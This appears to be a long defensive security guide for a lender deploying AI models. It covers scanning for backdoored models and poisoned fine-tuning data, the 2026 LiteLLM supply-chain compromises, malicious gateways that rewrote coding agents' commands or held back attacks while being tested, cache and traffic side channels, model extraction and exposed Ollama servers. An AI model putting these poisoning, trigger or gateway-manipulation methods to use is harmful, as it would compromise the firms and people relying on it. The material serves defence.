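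Hughes and colleagues searched for triggers more directly in their collection of about 800 backdoored models. They inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into some 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. They had put the real trigger on the list, which made the test easier. Even so, in models that were easy to mislead, many other tokens also produced bad behaviour and sometimes outranked the trigger.

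The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) has the opposite weakness. It labelled every clean model in the test "suspicious", so a firm could use it to investigate a model but not to approve one.

| Method | What it needs | Backdoors found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files | 36 of 41 with a fixed output; 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | 0 of 13 |
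| Khilar | The files, the base model and about five clean fine-tuned models | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors; 0 of 2 when the attacker trained against the method | 0 of 6, in a separate test |
| Hughes and colleagues, token search | The model's answers and a known behaviour to look for | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack | No overall rate |
| Tanveer | The files; a clean copy is optional | 4 of 5; the fifth was "suspicious" | 17 of 17 "suspicious" |

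The tests used few clean models, so even with no false alarms among 13 models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. The detection rates also apply only to backdoors like the ones in each test. Suppose the lender thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor with a fixed trigger and output. A clean result from Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner would lower that to about 0.12%, but it would hardly change the chance of a backdoor triggered by a topic.

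Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that someone who builds certain kinds of network can hide a backdoor that no efficient examination of the weights will find. Attackers who poison training data have less control over the weights, which may be why these scanners succeed as often as they do.

The lender could scan its candidate base model with Bullwinkel and colleagues' method, then scan it again after fine-tuning. It could first check that the scanner works on its own machines by running it on a model with a known, harmless backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies one such model, Gaperon-8B, which switches from English to French when given a nine-token Latin phrase.

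The supplier-matching model needs a different test because it outputs embeddings and so can't leak text. The lender could add several thousand phrases, one at a time, to the same invoice and measure how far each moves the embedding, then repeat this with the base model. If most phrases move it by about 0.01 in both models, but one moves it by 0.25 towards a particular supplier only in the fine-tuned model, the lender should find out where that phrase came from.

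### Reviewing a fine-tuning set

The lender can read the data used to fine-tune the approval model, which it cannot do for a downloaded model. Its review of this data starts with a record of each batch.

| Question | Example of an answer | What the lender does next |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | 12,000 invoices from the lender's archive and 8,000 from a vendor | Asks the vendor which companies supplied the 8,000 |
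| Does the licence allow this use? | The vendor permits commercial training but not redistribution | Keeps the fine-tuned model inside the firm |
| Does it contain personal data? | Sole traders' names, home addresses and bank accounts | Replaces them with invented details before training |
| What dates does it cover? | January 2024 to June 2026 | Tests on invoices from July 2026 onwards |
| Who could change it? | Four developers, two managers and the vendor's labellers | Removes unneeded access and logs each edit |

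Personal data needs particular care because a model can memorise a customer's details and repeat them. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the same kind of memorisation to find triggers. Deleting the original record later would not remove the details from the weights. The dates of the training data also matter, because testing a model on invoices it saw in training would make it look more accurate than it is.

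Next, the lender checks the labels. If 250 of the 20,000 invoices are poisoned, a reviewer who checks 300 at random has about a 98% chance of seeing at least one. If only 50 are poisoned, the chance falls to about 53%. A single wrong label looks like a clerical error, so a reviewer who finds one should check other invoices with similar wording.

Software can check all 20,000 invoices against other records and list every one labelled "approve" whose bank account did not match the supplier's at the time. This would find the 250 planted invoices immediately. Software can also look for phrases that always appear with the same label. If staff approve 90% of invoices, the chance that 250 unrelated invoices would all be labelled "approve" is less than one in 100 billion. The phrase search will produce some false alarms, because a reliable supplier's harmless slogan would also appear only on approved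 invoices.

These checks would miss the supplier who put the phrase on honest invoices, since the labels are right and the phrase looks like a slogan. To catch this, the lender can take the 500 most suspicious phrases and add each one to 20 invoices that the finished model correctly holds. This takes only 10,000 runs, because the lender has already used the training data to narrow the search from billions of phrases to 500. If adding one phrase makes the model approve all 20 invoices, the lender has found a trigger.

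The lender should run the same test on a clean baseline, a second model trained in the same way but without the data it distrusts, such as the vendor's 8,000 invoices. Without this baseline, the lender couldn't easily tell a planted trigger from a phrase that happens to confuse any model of that type. Hughes and colleagues trained a clean counterpart for each of their configurations. Comparing the two models can also reveal other side effects. Average scores on general tests changed by no more than about 2.5% in the backdoored models, but some scores on a test of truthfulness moved by up to 10%.

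The lender can limit how many examples of feedback collected in use come from any one supplier, and wait 60 days before adding them to the training set so that disputes have time to surface. It should also exclude the model's automatic approvals, because an invoice the model wrongly approved would otherwise become an example of a good one. Testing the model each month on a fixed set of invoices, with no new feedback added, would show whether its standards are drifting.

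### What a firm can learn about a hosted model

The lender can't use most of these methods on its hosted invoice reader, because Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, Khilar's comparison and Tanveer's scanner all need the model's files. The token search needs only the model's answers, so the lender could in principle run it through the API. But testing 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts would take 3.6 million requests, or $3,600 at an assumed tenth of a cent each. The search would find only single-token triggers for a behaviour the lender already had in mind, and the provider might replace the model before it finished.

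Provider disclosures supply some of the missing information. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, even if the weights are open. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, developers must list the names of large public datasets, the dates of web crawling and the most heavily used web domains. They must also state whether they trained on licensed data, their users' data or text that other models generated.

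The lender can use the summary to check a provider's promises. If the contract rules out training on customers' invoices but the summary lists data from business users, the lender should ask the provider to explain. Crawl dates can also show that a model learned nothing from the web about a recent change in tax rules.

A summary at this level of detail cannot show whether the data has been poisoned. It might name a large news site without revealing that someone had planted documents in the comments, and 250 poisoned documents among billions would not show up in it. It also doesn't identify individual labellers or the people who could edit the fine-tuning data. The lender can ask the provider whether it scans its own models for triggers, which version it scanned, and how many planted backdoors the scanner found in trials. The provider has the weights, so it could answer all three questions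 without revealing its training data.

If the provider won't answer, the lender has to assume the hosted model could contain a trigger and limit the damage a wrong output can do. Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's actions more practical than guaranteeing clean data, and these checks don't require access to the model's weights or training set. For the invoice reader, the lender already checks account numbers against its supplier records, which would block a redirected payment whatever phrase had caused it.

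## Securing the software packages and gateways that connect to a model

The lender's check on account numbers can stop a redirected payment but doesn't protect the server it runs on. A malicious package on that server could steal the passwords to the supplier database and the payment queue, and the keys to every model provider the lender uses. In 2026, attackers twice put malware into LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that many firms use.

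### The LiteLLM compromise of 24 March 2026

The attack began with a different product on 19 March, when attackers published a malicious release of Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security. Aqua had replaced its passwords and keys after an earlier break-in, but this took several days. The company believes the attackers could have used a key that still worked to copy the new ones, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026).

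LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy automatically. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that their company had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, so the system picked up the malicious one. Every step of the build also ran in the same environment, where the developers kept a long-lived token for publishing on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages. Trivy did not need the token, but the malware inside Trivy could read it.

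The attackers used the token to upload version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They left the project's public source code alone, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) explains that the malware in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway code. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware ran even if no program used LiteLLM. Both versions collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to an internet address that resembled LiteLLM's own. They also installed a second program that kept checking for further instructions and remained on the machine after the package was removed.

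According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI received the first warning 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. A bug helped expose the malware by making it start endless copies of itself, which crashed the computer, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*. Without the bug, the malware might have stayed on PyPI much longer.

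The number of victims is less certain, because one automated build system can download the same package many times a day. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack exposed about 2,500 organisations, but the figure was reconstructed and CloudSEK said it needed independent checking.

### How many installs took the newest version

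Pinning a package means fixing the exact version to install. PyPI estimated, based on normal traffic of 15 to 20 million installs a week, that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned and took the newest release. At that traffic level, LiteLLM would get about 226,000 to 302,000 installs in 152 minutes. The 119,000 malicious downloads are 39% to 53% of that total, which agrees with PyPI's estimate.

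The calculation assumes that traffic on a Tuesday morning matches the weekly average. If traffic that morning was 30% above average, the middle estimate would fall from 45% to 35%. The result also describes installs rather than firms, and the share of firms that don't pin versions could be quite different.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the malicious versions only about 40 minutes on PyPI, but PyPI gives a longer time. PyPI's time is more plausible, because at normal rates LiteLLM would be installed about 69,000 times worldwide in 40 minutes, far fewer than the 119,000 downloads that PyPI counted. A firm that searches its records for the malicious versions should therefore look beyond those 40 minutes. LiteLLM itself told users to check installs up to 16:00 UTC.

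### Why attackers want a gateway's keys

The lender's invoice reader needs a key for Provider A. A gateway that can also switch to Provider B needs keys for both, and a large bank's gateway might hold keys for ten providers and serve a hundred applications. An attacker who gets into that gateway can use the bank's accounts with all ten providers without breaking into any of them. The invoice reader's gateway also handles the text of every invoice.

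Thieves can easily profit from stolen model keys by running expensive models at the victim's expense. After a second attack on LiteLLM in October, the thieves began testing stolen Amazon cloud keys within about four and a half hours to see which AI models they could reach, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A spending limit on each key would cap the bill but would not stop a thief from reading confidential data.

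### What each defence would have done in March

A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package an application installs, including packages that other packages bring in. Listing these indirect packages mattered in March because some firms had received LiteLLM as a component of other AI software and may not have known they had it. If the lender had made its lock file the week before, its builds would have kept installing the older, clean version all day. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, was unaffected for the same reason. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` records versions but not hashes, so its output can't be used to detect a replaced file.

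A lock file does not protect a developer who updates it while a malicious version is available. An update at 11:00 UTC on 24 March would have recorded the malicious version of LiteLLM along with its correct hash. An installer set to ignore releases less than three days old would have chosen an earlier version, and PyPI quarantined the malicious ones well before three days had passed. This delay takes one line in a settings file for `uv`, a popular Python installer, and PyPI's report announced a similar setting for `pip`, the standard one.

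The delay only helps if other people find the malware in time. In March, a crash on somebody else's machine led to the discovery. But security companies also scan new releases, and several spotted the October attack within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). Three days is probably long enough to catch crude malware in a popular package, but may be too short for subtle malware in a package that few people use.

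An internal package mirror is a firm's own store of approved packages, like the store the lender keeps for model files. It would have helped in March only if a person or a rule had to approve new versions. A mirror that copies any package from PyPI on request would have delivered the malware, and might have kept a copy after PyPI removed the original. If the lender updates ten packages a week and staff spend 15 minutes approving each, approval takes 130 hours of staff time a year.

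Other defences were LiteLLM's responsibility. PyPI's Trusted Publishers system gives the build service a short-lived token for each release, so there is no permanent token to steal. The March attackers had uploaded their files directly, outside LiteLLM's normal release process, and an expired token would have been useless to them. Malware inside a build could still misuse a token during a release. The lender can't make a supplier adopt this system, but it can check whether a new release came through the supplier's usual process and hold back any that did not.

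Builds without production secrets would have stopped the attack earlier still. If LiteLLM had run its scanner in a separate environment, the malware in Trivy would have found no publishing token. At the lender, a test build that installed version 1.82.8 would have exposed only test passwords. The package could still have stolen real passwords once the application went into production. The lender should therefore let its payment server connect only to a short list of addresses, which would have stopped the malware from sending the secrets out.

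### A signed malicious release in October

LiteLLM adopted several of these defences after March, including short-lived publishing tokens, separate build environments and signed images. But on 21 October, its pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026).

The attack was possible because LiteLLM had accidentally published a configuration file in May containing the master key to an internal tool. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that staff noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. In October, an attacker used the key to reach the tool and take an access token that controlled all of the project's code. According to *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and the attacker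 went on to steal tokens from two engineers.

LiteLLM releases normally required approval from an account tied to one laptop. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* says the team had temporarily widened release rights that week so that two engineers could ship fixes every day. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another, so two people appeared to have agreed to it.

Short-lived tokens and signatures could not stop this attack, because the malicious release came through the official process. On the customer's side, a lock file or a three-day delay would still have kept version 1.107.0 out, since PyPI removed it in under two hours. But those settings cover only Python packages, and this time the attacker also poisoned the container images. Anyone who downloaded the image labelled "latest" or "main-stable" between 11:46 and 14:20 UTC received malware. A firm should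 request an image by its hash, just as the lender downloads a fixed revision of a model instead of "main".

Martin reports that the October release was downloaded about 49,000 times. According to Help Net Security, LiteLLM normally gets about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 230,000 in the time before PyPI quarantined the release. Using the same method as for March, this suggests that about 21% of installs took the newest version, compared with 40–50% in March. More firms may have started pinning versions or delaying updates, but the comparison is only rough because the download counts come from different sources.

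### When a delay postpones a security fix

The main objection to release delays is that they hold up security fixes as well as malware. After the March attack, for example, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a new release. It then disclosed a serious SQL injection flaw in the code that checks gateway keys, which affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 (LiteLLM, 2026). A firm that stayed on 1.82.6 avoided the malware but was exposed to this flaw.

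A three-day delay with an exception for security fixes avoids most of this problem. Dependabot and Renovate, two widely used tools that propose package updates, skip the delay for security fixes by default. They identify these fixes from published security advisories, so an attacker can't bypass the delay simply by calling a release urgent.

Sometimes the delay does no harm, because the fix comes out well before the public advisory. One LiteLLM flaw let any logged-in user make the gateway send its provider keys to an address the user chose. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) dates the release of the last fix on PyPI to 11 August and the advisory to 26 August. With a three-day delay, the lender could have installed the fix on 14 August, 12 days before the flaw became public.

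But attackers can also compare the old and new code to find the flaw that was fixed. LiteLLM warns that AI agents now make this fast enough for attackers to exploit the flaw before customers upgrade. In November it opened a private registry that distributes fixes for the most severe flaws before releasing them publicly. Three days may be too long to wait before fixing flaws this severe.

Delays can also turn into a habit of never upgrading. FutureSearch (2026), whose engineer first raised the alarm in March, became cautious about new LiteLLM versions and later deployed an old one with a billing fault, although a fix had been available for three weeks. Under the lender's rule, ordinary updates should therefore wait three days and then go into testing automatically. A security fix can be installed the same day, after a second person has read the advisory and the new version has run on an isolated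 machine.

### What 428 gateways did with the messages

A gateway's operator can read and change every message that passes through it, so it can steal from customers without using malware. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested how often operators abuse this access in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 gateways from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They connected a coding agent to each gateway, ran every returned command on an isolated machine, and watched for attacks. They also sent planted credentials through the gateways to see whether anyone used them.

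Nine gateways, eight free and one paid, changed the agent's commands so that the agent would run an attacker's code or install an attacker's package. Seventeen free gateways used Amazon cloud credentials planted for the study, and one free gateway emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet. More gateways may have copied the credentials, since an operator could wait until after the study to use them.

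The rate for paid gateways was 3.6% (one in 28), compared with 2% for free ones, but the sample is so small that the true rate for paid gateways could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. The study provides no evidence that paying for access makes it safe.

Testing a gateway beforehand may not help much either. According to Crosley's description of the full paper, one operator waited for 50 requests before altering anything. Another attacked only agents that ran commands without human approval, and only on projects in two programming languages. If the lender sent 40 test invoices through a gateway like the first operator's, all 40 answers would come back intact.

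Banks are more likely to use a cloud company's service or a software vendor's product under contract, or to run their own gateway, than to buy gateways like these. Liu and colleagues left out enterprise gateways and did not test LiteLLM or the well-known commercial service OpenRouter. Most of their sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates accounted for most of the free gateways. The results therefore do not show that 2% of a bank's possible suppliers are dishonest. An established company would risk lawsuits and its whole business if it rewrote customers' answers, so it has more to lose than an anonymous seller who can open another shop.

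A bank may still depend on a cheap gateway without knowing it, because one gateway can forward requests to another and the customer sees only the first. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected gateways as decoys, and strangers soon began routing traffic through them. The decoys received traffic from 440 coding sessions, 401 of which were running commands without human approval. The sessions exposed 99 credentials. When the bank asks vendors about the model underneath their products, it should also ask about gateways. It should ask its own developers too, since one of them may have signed up for a cheap service to use with a coding assistant.

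### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it proves | What it costs | Available in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection to the provider | No gateway operator handled the message | Separate code and keys for each provider | Yes |
| Self-hosted gateway | No outside gateway operator handled the message | Patching, monitoring and staff to fix it | Yes |
| Policy check that blocks by default | The action is on the firm's list of permitted actions | Upkeep of the list, and some false alarms | Yes |
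| Append-only log | What the firm sent and received | A little storage, and protection for the log | Yes |
| Response signed by the provider | Nobody changed the answer after the provider signed it | New software at providers, gateways and customers | Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that offered it in April |
| Attested secure hardware | Which program the gateway is running | Special servers, and a new check after each update | The hardware is; a gateway built for it may be hard to find |

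If the lender connects directly to a model instead of through a gateway, it still depends on the software package that makes the connection. In May 2026, attackers compromised the Python package of Mistral, a French model developer. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that LiteLLM was unaffected because it sent requests to Mistral's API without using that package. The lender could do the same with a few dozen lines of its own code, which it would then have to maintain.

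A lender that hosts its own gateway doesn't have to trust an outside operator, but it must keep the gateway running and up to date itself. Crosley counted 11 LiteLLM security advisories added to one Python database on a single day in October, although most had been public elsewhere for months. Ordinary bugs can also raise costs or interrupt service. In July, a faulty LiteLLM update interfered with the reuse of text that a model had already processed, and some customers' daily spending rose two- to threefold. In September, a memory fault took down one large customer's gateway and caused thousands of failed requests.

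The policy check works no matter who runs the gateway. Liu and colleagues built one that refused commands unless they used approved websites and packages. It blocked all 1,000 attacks in their main test and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. But when the attacker knew the rules and put the malicious program on an approved website, it blocked none of the attacks. They also tried flagging answers that looked unusual, which caught 89% of simple attacks but only about half of the disguised ones, with false alarms on 6.7% of harmless commands. The lender has an easier job than a firm with coding agents, because its software only needs to propose payments to accounts already in the supplier records.

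Logs take little storage. Liu and colleagues needed about 1.26 KB per entry, so 2,000 invoices a month would take up around 2.5 MB. Because nobody can edit or delete earlier entries in an append-only log, the lender can work out later which invoices passed through a dishonest gateway. To tell whether someone altered the answers it logged, the lender needs the provider's copy for comparison. The log must leave out passwords and keys. In March, LiteLLM found that one of its features could write customers' API keys into logs in readable form.

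Signed responses would let the customer detect an alteration immediately. Liu and colleagues propose that the provider sign the model's name, the action the model requested, the details of that action, and a random number from the customer that prevents anyone from reusing an old response. If a gateway changed account 6620 to another account, the signature would no longer match. Signing the model's name would also make it harder for a gateway to substitute a cheaper model undetected.

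The proposed signature does not cover the request, so a dishonest gateway could change the account number in the invoice text before forwarding it. The provider's model would then copy the wrong number, and the provider would sign the result. Including a hash of the request in the signed answer would fix this. A signature cannot stop a gateway from copying the invoice or any credentials in it.

Attested secure hardware can also protect confidentiality. The processor hides a program's memory from whoever operates the machine and produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that includes a hash of the program. Before sending an invoice, the lender checks that the hash matches a version of the gateway it has reviewed. The encrypted connection must end inside the protected memory, or the operator could read the text before it gets there. Attackers with physical access have bypassed the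 protections on some of these processors, so the lender would still need some trust in the company that houses them.

An attestation, like a matching hash, does not show that the program is safe. If a firm had run LiteLLM 1.107.0 on secure hardware in October and accepted any release with LiteLLM's signature, the attestation would have matched and the malware would have had the keys. To prevent this, the lender would have to approve each version itself, after the same three-day wait.

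Direct connections are the simplest choice for the lender, which has one main provider and perhaps one fallback. It would have at most two keys to protect and no gateway to patch. A bank with 50 applications and three providers would need up to 150 keys to connect directly, spread across many teams, and some teams would eventually lose one. The bank has a better case for a self-hosted gateway with three well-guarded keys, provided it can patch serious flaws in the gateway within a day.

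## Securing the model endpoint

The lender uses Provider A's endpoint for the invoice reader and its own for the matching model. At Provider A's endpoint, the lender can control which of its programs make requests and what they send. At its own endpoint, it also has to block outsiders and patch the server's software.

### Credentials that expire

The simplest way to call a hosted model is with an API key, a long string that the application sends with every request. Anyone who copies the key can use it until someone revokes it. If several applications share one key, the lender can't tell which of them leaked it, and revoking it stops all of them from calling the model. Each application should therefore have its own credential.

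A credential that expires within the hour is safer still. With workload identity federation, the lender's cloud platform gives the invoice reader a signed statement of its identity. The invoice reader sends this to the provider, which checks the signature against rules the lender has set and returns a temporary access token. Anthropic announced this for all Claude API endpoints in June 2026 (*Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*). OpenAI's *workload identity federation* works similarly and can also accept a certificate as proof of identity.

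A stolen token works only until it expires. But an intruder who controls the lender's server can keep requesting new tokens, so the server still needs protection.

A firm may also still be using permanent keys without knowing it. Aembit, which sells identity software, points out that an application will silently use an old key left in the `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` setting instead of the temporary token. The lender should delete its old keys and prevent developers from creating new ones. According to *Your AI Agent Doesn't Need an API Key*, Anthropic lets customers disable keys for an entire workspace, a subdivision of their account.

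The lender can use mutual TLS at its own endpoint. Ordinary TLS, the encryption behind secure web addresses, requires only the server to prove its identity with a certificate, while mutual TLS also requires one from the application. The lender can issue a certificate to its payment application and set the model server to refuse every other connection.

### What each application may do

A valid credential identifies the calling application. The lender also has to decide what that application may do, and might start with these rules.

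| Application | Model | Data it may send | Tools | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice reader | Provider A's approved version | Invoices and supplier contracts | None | $150 a day; 20,000 output tokens a minute |
| Developers' tests | The approved version and possible replacements | Made-up invoices | None | $50 a day |
| Supplier matching | The lender's own embedding model | Invoice text | None | 60 requests a minute |

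The provider's account settings or a small proxy run by the lender should enforce these rules, because a bug in the application could bypass rules enforced there. "None" in the tools column means the model can't search the web, run code or open other files, even if an invoice contains an instruction to do so.

Some cloud companies offer a private network route to the models they host. If the lender can also make the endpoint reject requests from anywhere else, a thief can't use a stolen credential from outside the lender's network. The provider still sees the full text of every invoice.

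For each request, the lender should log the time, the application, the model version, the number of tokens and whether the request succeeded. If 100 invoices arrive in a day and the invoice reader's credential makes 5,000 requests, either the software is repeating requests or someone else is using the credential. The lender can detect this without logging the invoice text, which would create another confidential archive.

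### A leaked key

Suppose a developer accidentally publishes an API key, and a thief uses it to generate 2 million output tokens a minute. At $10 per million, ignoring the cost of input, the lender loses $20 a minute, or $28,800 a day. A daily cap of $500 stops the thief after 25 minutes. If the provider's usage figures are ten minutes behind, the thief can spend another $200 before the cap takes effect.

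The same cap lets an attacker shut down the lender's payment service. If every application shares the $500, a thief who starts at 9:00 uses it up by 9:25, and the invoice reader stays down until the cap resets at midnight. An attacker could repeat this every day until someone revoked the key.

Separate budgets limit the damage to one application. If the key belongs to the developers' tests, their $50 budget runs out after two and a half minutes, and the invoice reader keeps running on its own budget. The two budgets total $200, so together they can't exhaust the account's $500 cap.

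Without a rate limit, the thief could use the invoice reader's own credential to spend its $150 budget in seven and a half minutes. A limit of 20,000 output tokens a minute would hold spending to 20 cents a minute, so the budget would last 12.5 hours, which gives staff time to notice. Assuming 300 output tokens per invoice, the invoice reader could still generate the output for the busiest day's 400 invoices in six minutes. But the thief's requests could use capacity the lender needs for its own, so the invoice reader's credential needs the strictest controls and the lender still needs its manual procedure.

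### Prompts the provider keeps

A provider may keep prompts for a time, for example to investigate abuse. If Provider A keeps each invoice for 30 days, it holds about 2,000 at any moment, and a break-in could expose them all. Features that store files or past conversations may have different retention periods, so the lender should check the period for each feature it turns on.

Researchers have developed ways to hide data from the provider, using cryptography or special hardware. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 50 defences for hosted models and found that customers could not adopt any of these protections without the provider's cooperation. The lender can still send less data on its own, such as only the page of Ashdown's contract that lists prices instead of all twelve.

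### Data that reaches another customer

Many providers use prompt caching to save computing power. When a new prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, the provider reuses its earlier work on that text and often reports how many tokens it reused. If two customers share a cache, one can send a guess and learn from the token count, or from a faster reply, whether the other recently sent the same text.

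*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks and found no cache sharing between accounts that connected directly. But accounts that connected through the gateway OpenRouter with its default settings shared caches at all three providers, because OpenRouter used its own credentials for every customer. The sharing stopped when each customer supplied their own provider key. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025, but the paper does not mention a fix.

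*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in five open-source gateways, including LiteLLM. None gave each customer a separate provider credential by default, and when customers shared a credential, all five let one customer detect another's cached text at both OpenAI and Anthropic. On one commercial service, the researchers also recovered eight unknown words in a row from a prompt they had planted.

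That recovery took 258 requests, but the researchers already knew each word was one of four. They estimated that recovery would take 98,370 requests if each word could be any of 2,048. An attacker also has to reproduce the beginning of the prompt exactly, often more than 1,000 tokens of it. The lender's prompts begin with its own instructions, so an outsider would first need a copy of them. Confirming that a firm has processed a known document is a more realistic threat than reading an unknown one.

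The lender connects directly, so this attack hardly affects it. A bank whose departments share a gateway is at greater risk, because staff in one department may know another's standard prompts. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and Anthropic's direct API by workspace, so the bank could give each department its own workspace at Anthropic. If the bank runs its own models with vLLM, a popular model server, it can add a secret value called a `cache_salt` to each department's requests to keep their caches apart. Sun and colleagues warn that rate limits only slow the attack.

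Retrieval can expose much more data than a cache can. If a vendor keeps several lenders' documents in one store, searches all of it, and relies on the model to ignore other firms' documents, a question about cleaning costs could return a competitor's contract. The software should limit each search to one customer's documents before the search runs, identifying the customer by the credential used to make the request, not by a name in the prompt.

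### What encrypted traffic reveals

Many chatbots stream their answers, sending each token as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text but not the size and timing of each piece. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether someone watching the network could infer a conversation's topic from these patterns.

One study sent 28 models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained software to tell the two groups apart. It projected that, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering, an observer could identify 5% to 20% of the money-laundering conversations for 17 of the models, with no false alarms. The projection may be too high because real traffic is more varied than the test data, although more training data made the attack stronger.

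OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to make changes. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text to each piece of the answer to disguise its length. On one Microsoft-hosted model, this reduced the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or thought this was probably enough to prevent practical attacks for now, though the score is still high.

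The invoice reader can avoid most of the problem by requesting the whole answer at once, since no one is waiting to read it as it is generated. An observer would then see only the answer's total size and how long it took. A bank's investigators would lose some convenience if their chatbot stopped streaming, but they have more to hide, because even the topic of their questions could reveal an investigation. Secure hardware at a gateway doesn't solve this. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves message lengths and timing visible.

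### Copying a model by querying it

Model extraction means copying a model by sending it many inputs and training another model on its answers. Extraction of Provider A's language model would mainly harm the provider, but the lender is also at risk if it offers its own fraud or credit model through an endpoint. A fraudster with a good copy can test thousands of false applications on it, then submit only one that the copy approves, so the lender would never see the failed attempts that might have raised suspicion.

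In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied simple models for tabular data. Their attack first tries varied inputs, then takes two with different results and searches between them. Suppose a credit model approves an applicant with an income of $60,000 and rejects an otherwise identical one with $30,000. The attacker tries $45,000, then keeps halving the gap based on each answer. After eight such queries, they know the cut-off to within about $117.

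The copies, made with at most 1,000 queries per model and only 100 for the smallest dataset, agreed with the originals on an average of 80.1% of new cases. Agreement was 87.5% for one model that predicted income from census data, but a copy that always predicted the lower income group might score 75% to 80%, because most people in that dataset belong to it. None of the datasets concerned fraud or credit. The attackers also had a few realistic examples to start from, knew what type of model they were copying and saw its probabilities as well as its decisions.

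Agreement between a copy and the original model can be even more misleading in fraud detection. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a useless copy that approves everything could agree with a good fraud model about 99% of the time. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use models' explanations, warns that high agreement on ordinary cases can hide mistakes in rare ones, and recommends reporting how agreement changes with the number of queries. To test its own model, the lender should measure how often applications designed to fool a copy also fool the original.

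Rate limits slow down attempts to copy a model. In the examples Magara and colleagues report, their attack sometimes did worse than older ones at 100 queries but had overtaken them by 250. If a lender allows each broker ten instant credit decisions a day, one broker needs 100 days to make 1,000 queries, but someone with 50 accounts needs only two. The limit should apply to each verified person or company, with an alert when many accounts send similar applications. A model that only processes full loan applications is harder to copy, because each query needs a plausible applicant.

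The lender can also return a decision without a score. This withholds useful information from an attacker, although the halving method needs only decisions. Hiding explanations may achieve less than it seems, because Magara and colleagues' attack used none and still outperformed an older attack that did. More detailed explanations can be riskier. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) describes how to copy some models exactly using answers about what change would have reversed a decision. Magara and colleagues object that this attack needs an unusually precise explanation service, which few real systems offer. A lender can give a rejected applicant useful reasons without offering unlimited automated answers to "what if" questions.

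### Running a model server

Strangers who can reach a self-hosted server may be able to copy the model directly instead of through queries. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, has no built-in login. Its standard installation accepts connections only from the same machine, but its usual setup with Docker, a tool for packaging software, also accepts them from other machines. Without a firewall, the Docker setup can expose the model to the public internet.

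For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues scanned the internet daily for a year and found 152,137 addresses that had an open Ollama server at some point. The number open rose 53.3% over the year, to 16,059 on the last day, 13 February 2026. Many of the addresses belonged to cloud and hosting companies. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports a separate scan that found models firms had fine-tuned themselves, and warns that strangers could use the computing power for free and copy the weights. *OllamaDrama* (2026) adds that Ollama can forward requests to cloud models, so an open server might also let strangers use the owner's cloud account.

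Known flaws in Ollama from 2024 and 2025 let attackers run their own code on a server, read its files, crash it or use it without permission. For five of these flaws, Xu and colleagues found that only 0.43% to 2.90% of addresses running a vulnerable version later upgraded. Many of the other addresses disappeared, and their owners may have moved to a new server, so not all of them stayed vulnerable. Even so, few owners seem to update a server once it is running.

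The lender's matching model should accept connections only from the same machine or from a proxy that checks certificates. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) recommends this arrangement and warns that a login page does not protect the model if outsiders can reach the API directly. The proxy should forward only embedding requests, since Ollama's API can also download, copy and delete models.

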